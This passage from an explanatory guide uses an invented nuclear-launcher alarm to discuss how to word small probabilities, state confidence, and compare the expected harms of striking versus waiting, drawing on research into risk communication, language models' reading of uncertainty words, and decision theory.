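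Whatever its origin, "three in a million" makes sense as an overall risk only if the chance of a serious mistake in the physics was also tiny, or if such a mistake was very unlikely to cause disaster. The atmosphere did not ignite, and research since then supports Bethe. But American weapons physicists later made a serious mistake about lithium, so near-perfect confidence in a new calculation would have been hard to justify in 1942.

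Critics can reasonably object that this formula lets anyone inflate any risk. An official who wants a war could use it to make a reassuring assessment look frightening. If the 1 in 1,000 in the example is raised to 10%, the same report of one in a million becomes a risk of about 0.5%. The formula also raises small estimates proportionally far more than it lowers large ones. With the original allowance, an estimate of one in a million rises fiftyfold, while an estimate of 20% falls only slightly.

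People should have to justify the two added numbers. The chance that the model is unsound should come from its record, such as how often reviewers have found serious errors in similar analyses. The risk if it is unsound should be what staff would have estimated without the model, usually the base rate. With a 5% chance that the model is unsound and the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 for a 72-hour window, a reported one in a million becomes about six in a million. Anyone who wants to use 10% instead of the base rate has to explain why an attack would be a thousand times as likely just because the model is unsound.

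The allowance for doubt about the model should appear on its own line, so that readers can see how much of the total comes from it rather than from the evidence. Staff should add it only once; otherwise, each office that handles the estimate might add its own. Estimates used to argue for acting need the same allowance. If State A's planners report a one-in-a-million chance that striking the launchers would start a nuclear war, their analysis may be unsound too.

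## Choose the words, numbers and time window

State A's staff have calculated a 0.45% chance of attack, given the launcher alarm. They must now write this up for a head of government, who may read it in the middle of the night after other officials have shortened it. Replacing the figure with an official phrase would lose most of its information, but few people can picture a 0.45% chance.

### What the official scales do to 0.45%

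Depending on the base rate, the calculation gave 4.3%, 0.45% or 0.045%. Four official scales would describe those results as follows.

| Calculated chance | British analysts (2025) | US analysts (2015) | NATO intelligence (2016) | UK National Risk Register (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Remote chance | Almost no chance, or remote | Highly unlikely | 3 out of 5 |
| 0.45% | Remote chance | No term | Highly unlikely | 2 out of 5 |
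| 0.045% | Remote chance | No term | Highly unlikely | 1 out of 5 |

NATO's scale is the coarsest, with only five phrases, and the lowest covers everything under 10% (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*). An allied headquarters that translated a British "remote chance" into NATO's terms would group it with a 9% chance.

A reader who knows only the phrase has little choice but to assume a figure near the middle of its range, which Friedman and Zeckhauser point out often grossly exaggerates the danger. The middle of the British range is 2.5%, more than five times State A's figure, and the middle of NATO's is 5%, eleven times as high as State A's.

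The National Risk Register is the British government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country. Its likelihood scores separate chances of 1% to 5%, 0.2% to 1%, and below 0.2%, so all three of State A's results get different scores. A warning tool could use similar scores, but it would need to divide the lowest class, which is also open-ended and includes both one in a thousand and one in a million. It would also need a different time window, because the register's percentages for deliberate attacks cover two years and staff cannot look up a 72-hour figure directly. A scale in steps of ten (1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on) would solve the first problem, but its steps would hardly need names, because staff could use the percentages themselves.

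### Words, numbers or both

Agencies hope that publishing a scale will make everyone read its phrases the same way. Mandel and Irwin tested this on 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the NATO scale and then an invented intelligence forecast of the chance that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. One group read the chance as a word, either "likely" or "unlikely". A second group read the word with its range beside it, and a third read only the range, such as "60% to 90%". Everyone then gave a best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

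Among participants who had seen the full scale, only 40% of those given a word alone answered within the official range, compared with 69% in each of the other two groups. The median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, partly because many people given only a word answered 50%. About half the participants looked at the scale again before answering. This helped those given only a word, but they still did worse than those given numbers.

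Putting the word next to the number worked no better than giving the number alone, and it may do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe an earlier experiment by Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the risks of a cancer treatment. Some saw a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only "up to 1 in 10". Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that saw the word overestimated it far more.

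Words such as "unlikely" can convey advice as well as odds. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people in one experiment and another 601 in a second to imagine a financial adviser's forecast that a share was "unlikely" to rise, or had "about a 20% chance" of rising (25% in the second experiment). Other groups saw "likely" or a high percentage. Participants judged that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. "Unlikely" points towards the share not rising, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" points weakly the other way, because it mentions that the share might rise.

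Word choice would sway readers of State A's page in the same way. A writer can describe the same 0.45% chance as "an attack is unlikely", which reads as advice to relax, or "there is a chance of attack", which reads as advice to prepare. Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast in numbers and putting any advice in a separate, reasoned argument. Their results also suggest that a vague word such as "remote" may not protect an analyst's reputation if the attack comes. When the adviser had called a rise unlikely and the share then rose, people thought less of the adviser who had used a word than of the one who had used a number.

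Numbers also keep information that is lost in phrases. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events, made by 1,832 people, to the coarser steps that official phrases allow. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme estimates or short deadlines. But even whole percentages, the finest of the common scales they list, would record 0.45% as zero. Their result supports using numbers in general and does not show whether anyone can usefully tell 0.1% from 0.4%.

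A common objection to using numbers is that they look more scientific than they are and will embolden the reader. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages for likelihood. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the objection on 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. Readers given numbers were less willing to back the proposed action and more open to gathering information first, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

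In the same experiments, people who had to produce estimates were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor at estimating. Ministers should still receive numbers, but analysts should base them on recorded base rates and false alarms where possible, rather than on intuition.

Officials who estimate probabilities by intuition tend to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners, mostly about checkable facts. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Those they called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, more than double the 5% upper limit of the American range for that phrase. Answers of 0% or 100% were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants'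 overconfidence significantly improved officials' scores.

The 12% figure does not apply to every "remote" threat, because Friedman's questions were a quiz in which many of the statements were true. Attacks are much rarer than true statements in a quiz, so the same overconfidence would produce a different error rate. His advice to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than 10% suits questions with no strong base rate, but would be absurd for a nuclear launch. His warning about 0% does apply, and no tool should show that figure for an event that is physically possible.

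None of these studies tested how readers understand a chance below 5%. The lowest chance Mandel and Irwin tested was a range of 10% to 40%, and the lowest Collins and Mandel tested was 20%. The main findings of Friedman and colleagues are about numbers in general and don't separate out very small chances. Friedman's "remote chance" answers do reach the bottom of the scale, but they measure how well officials estimate chances rather than how well they understand estimates they read. The case for giving a number at 0.45% therefore rests partly on extrapolation and partly on the arithmetic of the ranges, which doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

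### What a language model means by "unlikely"

If a language model drafts the page, how it interprets the phrases matters too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 models on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model assigned a number from 0 to 100 to each expression ten times, and the paper compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

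The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers almost exactly matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions were higher. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people, and most models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. The gap appeared wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but the difference averaged only about two points and could be due to chance.

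A model may use "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do. If it writes "an attack is unlikely", the reader may be falsely reassured. If it summarises an analyst's report containing the same word, it may treat the threat as greater than the analyst meant.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, at 4.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 6.6 points. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. One of them, when asked to explain its number for "impossible", sometimes reversed the scale and in one run answered 90%. Even an average error of 4.5 points is ten times State A's whole estimate, though newer models may do better and the error may be smaller near zero than in the middle of the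 scale.

The language of a prompt can also change how a model interprets expressions of uncertainty. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 such expressions, and that its median reading of "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but staff who give foreign-language intercepts to a current model should run the same check on it.

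The simplest precaution is to keep the model from converting probabilities between numbers and words. It should pass on the number, and if house rules require an official phrase, ordinary software can look the phrase up in a table. If an incoming report contains only a phrase, staff should ask its author for the number before the model summarises the report.

### Say how far the figure could move

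Even official assessments do not always separate probability from analytic confidence. The US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a table of fourteen probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues note that its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or about the evidence.

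Friedman and Zeckhauser propose defining confidence by how far an estimate could move if analysts gathered more information within a stated time. They call this responsiveness. A leader who hears "low confidence" learns that the evidence is thin, but not whether waiting until morning would improve it. Staff can check a statement of responsiveness by averaging the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. The result must equal today's estimate, because analysts who expect the estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

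The invented case shows how much this adds. Suppose State A expects a second, independent system of the same quality to report within four hours. Another alarm would lift the chance of attack to about 17%, and silence would cut it to about 0.05%. The chance of a second alarm is about 2.4%, and the sum comes out as it should:

0.024 × 17% + 0.976 × 0.05% ≈ 0.45%.

In about 98 cases out of 100, waiting four hours would reduce an alarming figure to almost zero. The head of government could not learn this from the phrase "moderate confidence".

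In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three parts. These are how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable analysts could disagree, and how much the estimate could change with new information, which they call responsiveness. They tested the split on 223 security professionals at the US National War College, using invented decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel. In the rescue, the chance that the hostages were in the building was 60% or 75%. All three parts of confidence influenced the answers. Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether people wanted to gather more information first, as it should.

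When force is an option, the reliability of the evidence matters separately from the probability. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because his analysts could find no other parts of the programme. Bush understood this combination of near-certainty and thin evidence, a combination that researchers at the National Intelligence University later called nonsensical. By Hayden's account, Bush said that his policy required an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike hard to justify, and that the United States would not attack. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

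Friedman and Zeckhauser would have merged the conflicting 2011 estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound into a single figure. Averaging four of the reported estimates gives about 69%. They would have given the lowest estimate less weight, because it came from a team under orders to argue the sceptical case. Analysts are better placed than a president to judge which colleagues' estimates deserve more weight, so they should combine the estimates before they meet the president.

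The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject this reading in *The Point Of Probabilities*, arguing that President Barack Obama's "50-50" was never an estimate. They say Obama meant that he did not know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide anyway, and that the percentages he had been offered hid that ignorance by seeming precise. In a later *60 Minutes* interview, replayed by KUER (2014), Obama said it was "still a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. This lends their view some support, since he seems to have used both pairs of numbers loosely, to mean "we can't be sure".

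Kay and King are probably right about what Obama meant, but that does not show he would have been better off without a figure, since he had to act on some sense of the odds either way. When a president says "50-50" to mean "unknown", another official may also record it as an estimate of 50%.

Their complaint is stronger for very small chances, because one high estimate can dominate the average. If State A's staff found all three base rates equally plausible, the single figure would be about 1.6%, and nearly all of it would come from the most pessimistic assumption. So the page should show one figure for the decision and, directly below it, the assumption that would change that figure most. State A's staff can print 0.45% as the figure only if they have reasons to give the 1-in-1,000 base rate very little weight.

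The tools should not pick the highest probability estimate just to be safe. Friedman and Zeckhauser say this confuses how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. The head of government would then count the severity of an attack twice, once in the inflated probability and again when choosing a response.

### One risk, several impressions

The form of a number affects the impression it leaves, even when the number is correct and honestly presented. Psychologists have found that people sometimes give small chances too much weight and sometimes too little. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, yet 83% chose the certain loss. They gave the small chance too much weight, much as people do when they buy insurance.

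Strong feelings can make people neglect probability almost entirely. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the sums were $1 and $18. A nuclear strike is more frightening than an electric shock, so a fall in its probability from 0.45% to 0.05% may reassure a minister much less than it should.

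People who learn about a rare event from experience tend to make the opposite error. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes one at a time chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, partly because many of them never saw the rare outcome. A duty officer who has sat through fifty false alarms could therefore give a probability too little weight, while a head of government reading about a first alarm could give the same probability too much. These experiments mostly used small stakes and people with no special training, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to officials in a crisis.

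The table sets out five true ways of describing State A's alarm.

| Form | Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.45% chance of a launch | Precise, but hard to picture and easy to misread as 45% or 4.5% |
| Frequency of alarms | About 1 alarm in 220 comes before an attack | Makes the false alarms visible |
| Chance of no attack | More than 99.5% chance of no launch | Reassures, and may discourage cheap precautions |
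| Chance device | About as likely as rolling three sixes with three dice | Gives a feel for the size without adding fear |
| Change | Up from 1 in 10,000 to about 45 in 10,000 | Shows that the alarm matters and that the chance is still small |

Frequencies help people reason. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people correctly solved problems like the launcher calculation 46% of the time when they saw counts of cases, against 16% when they saw percentages. But frequencies can also make a risk more frightening. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. The share who refused rose from 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence to 41% when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would, presumably because they imagined the twenty. Counting alarms is safer than counting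 attacks, since "1 alarm in about 220" makes readers picture many alarms and one real attack.

The tool should show the chance that nothing happens alongside the chance of an attack. Mandel and Irwin found that people's estimates were the same whether a forecast described civilians surviving or dying. That is mildly encouraging, although they asked people only what the probability was, not what anyone should do about it. The tool should also describe alternatives to an attack, because officials apparently find it easier to imagine why a claim is true than why it is false. Friedman asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely its exact opposite was, and the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. He suggests that analysts weigh several explanations together, and cites Iraq's aluminium tubes, which American analysts in 2002 took for parts of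 nuclear centrifuges but which were for conventional rockets. For State A, the tool should name the exercise and the fear of being attacked as possible explanations alongside the attack.

Laypeople need context to tell small chances apart, but comparisons with familiar risks need care because few everyday dangers are neutral. Comparing a small chance of catastrophe with the risk of a car journey suggests that the reader should accept it, while comparing it with the risk of a reactor accident suggests the opposite. Dice and coins avoid this problem. Coins can illustrate almost any small chance, since the chance of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand and the chance of twenty in a row is about one in a million.

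The time window can change the impression more than any of these. The danger of 1 in 1,000 a year that comes to about 1% over ten years reaches 6.8% over seventy, roughly a lifetime:

1 − 0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 6.8%.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in the 1970s that people were more willing to wear seat belts after seeing the risk of a crash over a lifetime of driving than after seeing the risk for a single trip. A writer with an agenda can likewise choose a time window that makes a risk look larger or smaller. State A's 0.45% over 72 hours is about 1 in 16,000 for each hour, which sounds negligible. If the same risk applied to every 72-hour window in a year, the annual risk would be 42%. That figure sounds alarming, but it is wrong because the launchers will not be leaving their garrisons all year.

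The time window should match the decision. A 72-hour window is right for deciding whether to wake an ally's leader or put crews on alert for the next three days, while a ten-year window is better for deciding whether to build a new radar. Staff should not put a 72-hour figure for one danger next to an annual figure for another. Once a window has begun, they should recalculate the figure before anyone uses it again.

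### Wording for State A's report

The text below puts the event and the deadline first, and gives the number without an official phrase for the probability. If the rules require one, it can go in a footnote. The text gives the probability and the quality of the evidence in separate sentences, as the American standards require. It is based on the assumptions that staff have good reason to prefer the middle base rate and that the second system will report by 06:00.

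> We estimate a 0.45% chance (about 45 in 10,000) that State B will launch at least one nuclear-armed missile at our territory or armed forces between 02:00 on 4 June and 02:00 on 7 June, Greenwich time. Before its launchers moved, our estimate was 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 220 alarms of this kind comes before an attack. The others come from exercises, or from State B moving launchers because it fears we will attack. We cannot yet tell which of these explains tonight's movement. We have good evidence that the launchers moved, but poor evidence on how often such crises end in attack. If attacks are ten times as common as we assume, the chance is 4.3%. If they are a tenth as common, it is 0.045%. A second, independent system will report by 06:00. There is about a 2% chance that it will also raise an alarm, which would increase our estimate to about 17%. Otherwise our estimate will fall to about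 0.05%.

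## Set the danger of using force beside the danger of waiting

State A's head of government must now choose a response to a 0.45% chance of attack. Staff therefore need an action threshold for each possible response, and to set one they have to estimate the harm the response itself could do.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government can respond when no attack is coming, or fail to respond when one is. Call the cost of a needless response c₁ and the cost of a missed attack c₂. If the chance of attack is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₁, and waiting has an expected cost of p × c₂. The two are equal when

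p = c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂).

Responding does less expected harm than waiting when the probability of an attack is above a threshold set by how harmful each mistake would be. The threshold is 50% if responding by mistake and waiting by mistake are equally harmful, and 91% if responding by mistake is ten times as harmful, as in some of the tests by Yamin and colleagues. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) gives the same rule as odds. It says to hold off as long as the odds of attack are lower than the harm of attacking by mistake divided by the harm of mistakenly holding back.

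Working backwards through the formula shows what a decision assumes. Anyone who acts at a 1% chance of attack is treating a missed attack as at least 99 times as bad as a needless response. Hardly anyone would dispute that for a hotline call, since a needless one means an awkward conversation. For a war, it is a bold claim. Following the rule attributed to Dick Cheney, to treat a 1% chance as a certainty, means making that claim for every response, including war.

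An estimate of c₁ is far too low if it leaves out the chance that a needless strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. Suppose that striking State B's launchers would kill 20,000 people and that a nuclear attack would kill 10 million. If c₁ counts only those 20,000 deaths, a missed attack is 500 times as bad as a needless strike, and the threshold is about 0.2%. State A's 0.45% is more than twice that, so a strike would seem justified.

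### When force can start the same war

A fuller comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that State B attacks if State A waits
- H, the deaths such an attack would cause
- D, the deaths a strike would cause for certain
- r, the chance that the strike sets off the same catastrophe
- e, the share of the original threat that the strike removes

Waiting costs pH expected deaths. Striking costs D + rH + (1 − e)pH, where the last term is the part of the threat that survives the strike. Striking therefore does less expected harm only if

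p > (r + D/H) ÷ e.

The two-error formula gives the same threshold when c₁ is the loss from a needless strike and c₂ is the loss from failing to strike when an attack is coming. The first loss is D + rH. The second is the deaths a strike would have prevented minus those it would have caused, or eH − D − rH.

As H grows, D/H shrinks towards zero, and the decision comes to depend on how p compares with r/e. An official who wants force then can't win the argument by describing a worse catastrophe, because the strike might set off that catastrophe too. This holds only if force risks a disaster of the same size. If the enemy could do little in reply, a large H would count almost entirely against waiting.

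For the invented case, let r be 5% and e be 0.6, with the other figures as before.

Waiting: 0.0045 × 10,000,000 = 45,000 expected deaths

Striking: 20,000 + 0.05 × 10,000,000 + 0.4 × 45,000 = 538,000 expected deaths

Threshold: (0.05 + 0.002) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 8.7%

Striking leads to about twelve times as many expected deaths as waiting. The sum for striking is slightly too high because it counts some people as dying in two nuclear wars, but the excess here is only about 900 expected deaths.

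If State A struck after each of 220 such alarms, about one of the alarms would be real. On average, the strikes would prevent 0.6 nuclear wars and start 11.

Changing p or D does little to rescue the strike. The most pessimistic of the three base rates gives a 4.3% chance of attack, which is half the threshold. If all 20,000 certain deaths were in State B and State A's government gave them no weight, the threshold would fall only from 8.7% to 8.3%. The result depends far more on r:

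| Chance that the strike starts a nuclear war (r) | Expected deaths from striking | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,000 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 48,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 138,000 | 2% |
| 5% | 538,000 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 1,038,000 | 17% |

If r is 0.1%, the threshold is so close to State A's 0.45% that a small error in any input could reverse the answer. If r is zero, striking looks better than waiting. A tool that shows p without r may lead readers to assume that r is zero, so the assessment has to show r as prominently as p and explain where it came from. The evidence for r is at least as thin as the evidence for p, since both depend on how a nuclear-armed government would behave in a situation with almost no precedent.

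### Compare force with the best alternative

Doing nothing is seldom the only alternative to force. Suppose a hotline call to State B's leader would cut the chance of attack from 0.45% to 0.30%, perhaps by convincing State B that no strike is coming. Expected deaths would fall from 45,000 to 30,000, with almost no downside. The call would be better even than a strike that had no chance of starting a nuclear war, because that strike would still result in 38,000 expected deaths. A tool that compared the strike only with waiting would leave out this better option.

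A call can also go wrong, by sounding like an ultimatum or revealing how much State A's satellites can see. The call removes a third of the threat, so by the same formula it would do net harm only if it had more than a 0.15% chance (about 1 in 670) of setting off the war.

### How each side's precautions raise the other's estimate

So far p has been fixed, but it can change because State B is also estimating what State A will do. State B may have moved its launchers out of their garrisons because of that estimate. If State A then puts its bombers on alert, State B has more reason to be afraid, and p rises.

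Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He compared it to a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other is afraid. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for RAND, Schelling asked whether this fear could multiply a small chance of attack between two rational players.

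In the simplest version of Schelling's model, the players' fear of each other doesn't gradually make an attack more likely. The model gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attacks 0, and falling victim to surprise −0.5. Each player also has some chance of attacking irrationally, and both know what it is. If that chance is 20% for each, holding off is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold off, and fear doesn't raise either player's chance of attacking above 20%. If either player's chance of attacking irrationally rises above 50%, both attack at once.

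Fear can spiral between governments with imperfect warning systems, as it can between nervous people, and make an attack more likely without anyone deciding to attack. A government that becomes more afraid of missing an attack will respond to weaker evidence. It then has more false alarms, any of which could lead it to attack by mistake. That danger gives the other government good reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

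An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose each government's chance of attacking is 0.2% plus half the chance it sees in the other. Both end up at 0.4%. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both reach 2%. If each adds all of it, the estimates keep rising and never settle. Similarly, the process in Schelling's model is stable only if the product of the two sides' responses is less than one.

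Both governments would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence, but neither can check how long the other would wait for confirmation. Schelling suggested changes that an adversary could observe, such as building forces that are visibly unsuited to surprise attack. A richer state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He cautioned that some technical improvements could make matters worse by leading both sides to accept more false alarms.

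The spiral also depends on how vulnerable the weapons are. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) defined a "critical risk", the chance of enemy attack above which a government would prefer to strike first. Measured in deaths, the critical risk is the number of people a government expects to lose if it strikes first divided by the number it expects to lose if the enemy does. Suppose State B expects to lose 10 million people if State A strikes first and 6 million if State B does, because State A's submarines would survive to retaliate. State B's critical risk is then 60%. If State A instead keeps its weapons where a surprise attack would destroy nearly all of them, State B might expect to lose only 500,000 people by striking first, which would lower its critical risk to 5%. Ellsberg warned that at that level, a strike could look rational in response to the ambiguous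 signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would have deterred little, despite adding to the number of missiles, because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. But they would have been very useful in an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have had more reason to expect an American attack and to strike first to forestall it. Submarine-launched missiles avoided most of these problems.

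Staff should therefore estimate p again for each option, assuming that State B will notice it. If putting the bombers on alert doubled the chance of attack from 0.45% to 0.9%, the alert would add 45,000 expected deaths, not counting any lives it might save. Moving crews into shelters is less likely to raise the chance of attack, though State B might see even that as preparation for war.

### The dispute over tiny chances of vast harms

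Expected deaths are a small probability multiplied by a large death toll, and philosophers disagree about how far to trust such products. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life for a wallet worth about one happy day, so the expected profit is nearly 100 happy days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

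Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal partly defends himself by giving a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times. Likewise, an adviser who raises the death toll from 10 million to a billion should have to show that the larger attack is as likely as the smaller one.

Bradley Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, he suggests a cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion, although he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones. State A's 0.45% is about nine trillion times that cut-off, so Monton's argument does not justify ignoring the launcher alarm.

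A much higher cut-off would be dangerous and could even favour force. Suppose State A's officials ignored every chance below 0.2%, and planners put r at 0.1%. The officials would then ignore both the 0.1% chance that a strike starts a nuclear war and the 0.18% chance that State B attacks in spite of the strike. Striking would appear to cause only the certain 20,000 deaths, fewer than the call would. But if officials added the two chances into a single 0.28% chance of nuclear war, they would have to count it, and the expected deaths from striking would return to 48,000.

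In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) identify this flaw in general terms: the answer depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. They construct a better version that nearly ignores the extreme ends of the range of results, but find that it also has implausible consequences.

Their paradox begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day. Any theory of value, they show, must have one of three unwelcome features:

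- Recklessness: it will give up any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a vast one.
- Timidity: it can let a tiny increase in risk outweigh any gain, however large.
- Non-transitivity: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The version with harms in place of benefits is closer to State A's problem. In that version, under a reckless theory, one should accept a guaranteed great harm to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity at least as troubling as recklessness. Their paper sets out the drawbacks of each way of avoiding the paradox, rather than simply defending multiplying probability by value.

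*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the reckless conclusion. In its main example, a donor can save one life for certain or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson argues, from premises weaker than expected value theory, that although choosing the research seems absurd, refusing every such gamble leads to worse absurdities, including choices that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also gives reasons to distrust intuitions about small probabilities, including a study in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

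The dispute is still open. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examined Wilkinson's argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. Wilkinson later replied to objections from Russell and others in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares ordinary decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for everyday objects but fails at extreme speeds.

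State A doesn't need to wait for an answer, because its probabilities are far larger than the ones that cause the problem, and force carries its own risk of the catastrophe. Someone who accepts Wilkinson's conclusion must multiply the vast harm by r as well as by p. Neither p nor r has a precise value, which is a more practical difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory.

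### Precautions have risks of their own

Some people propose planning without a probability when nobody can agree on one. In *Improving DOD Adaptability and Capability to Survive Black Swan Events*, Burns and Miller (2014) urge the US Department of Defense to prepare for the consequences of rare disasters instead of trying to predict their likelihood. They would drop the usual risk matrix, which plots likelihood against consequence, because it gives unlikely catastrophes a lower priority. Most of their remedies are modest, such as broader planning exercises, more adaptable officers, and basic equipment that works without the internet.

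That is good advice for measures that help in many disasters and threaten nobody. A country that can feed itself during a pandemic or a cyberattack is better off, however likely either is. But Burns and Miller also quote Nick Bostrom's call for "decisive preventive action" against threats to human survival. If an official took that to include a military strike, ignoring likelihood would be reckless, because without p and r the official could not tell whether a strike would reduce the danger or add to it.

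The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a more careful principle for catastrophes. He wants governments to take unlikely disasters seriously in proportion to the full harm they could do, to buy a margin of safety when the odds are unknown, as people buy insurance, and to count the downsides of the precaution itself. He has long criticised stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any step that might cause grave harm, because they forbid everything. Such a rule would forbid State A to wait, because State B might attack, and also forbid it to strike, because a strike might start the war.

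Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener applied a similar argument to terrorism in 2006. They treated preventive war, including the invasion of Iraq, as a kind of precaution and asked what new risks it created, such as civilian deaths and more recruits for terrorist groups. A government that demands precaution against an attack ought to apply the same caution to its own use of force. State A does this by including D and r in its calculation.

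### The best case for striking early

A serious argument for early force can be made without inflating a tiny probability. Suppose State A's weapons are vulnerable, and it may lose them if it waits for proof. State B's launchers are still near their garrisons tonight and easy to hit, but they will have scattered by morning. Their crews are not yet ready to fire, so a strike tonight is unlikely to provoke a nuclear response. On this argument, if force will work only tonight, insisting on more evidence amounts to deciding never to use it.

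If r were 0.1% and e were 0.9, the threshold would be 0.33%. State A's 0.45% would exceed it, and the conclusion could follow. A strike on a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons could come closer to these conditions, because the target could not retaliate with a nuclear attack. Whether such a strike would be legal is a separate question.

In State A's case, the argument's premises are hard to reconcile. If State B is about to attack, its crews are probably ready, and r is not low. If the crews are far from ready, State A has more time to gather evidence. A strike that misses some launchers also gives the surviving crews a strong reason to fire before State A strikes again, so planners can't choose r and e independently.

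An r of 0.1% deserves suspicion in its own right. It amounts to saying that 999 out of 1,000 such strikes would pass without a nuclear war. Suppose, using the allowance for model error that Toby Ord and colleagues proposed, that there is a 5% chance that the planners' analysis is unsound, and that r is really 5% if it is. Then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%.

Even with e at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.6%, and 0.45% no longer exceeds it.

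The closing window is a weaker argument for striking now than it sounds. The figure of 45,000 expected deaths from waiting is already based on State A doing nothing, so losing the chance to strike later can't raise it. Losing that chance only removes the benefit of being able to decide later.

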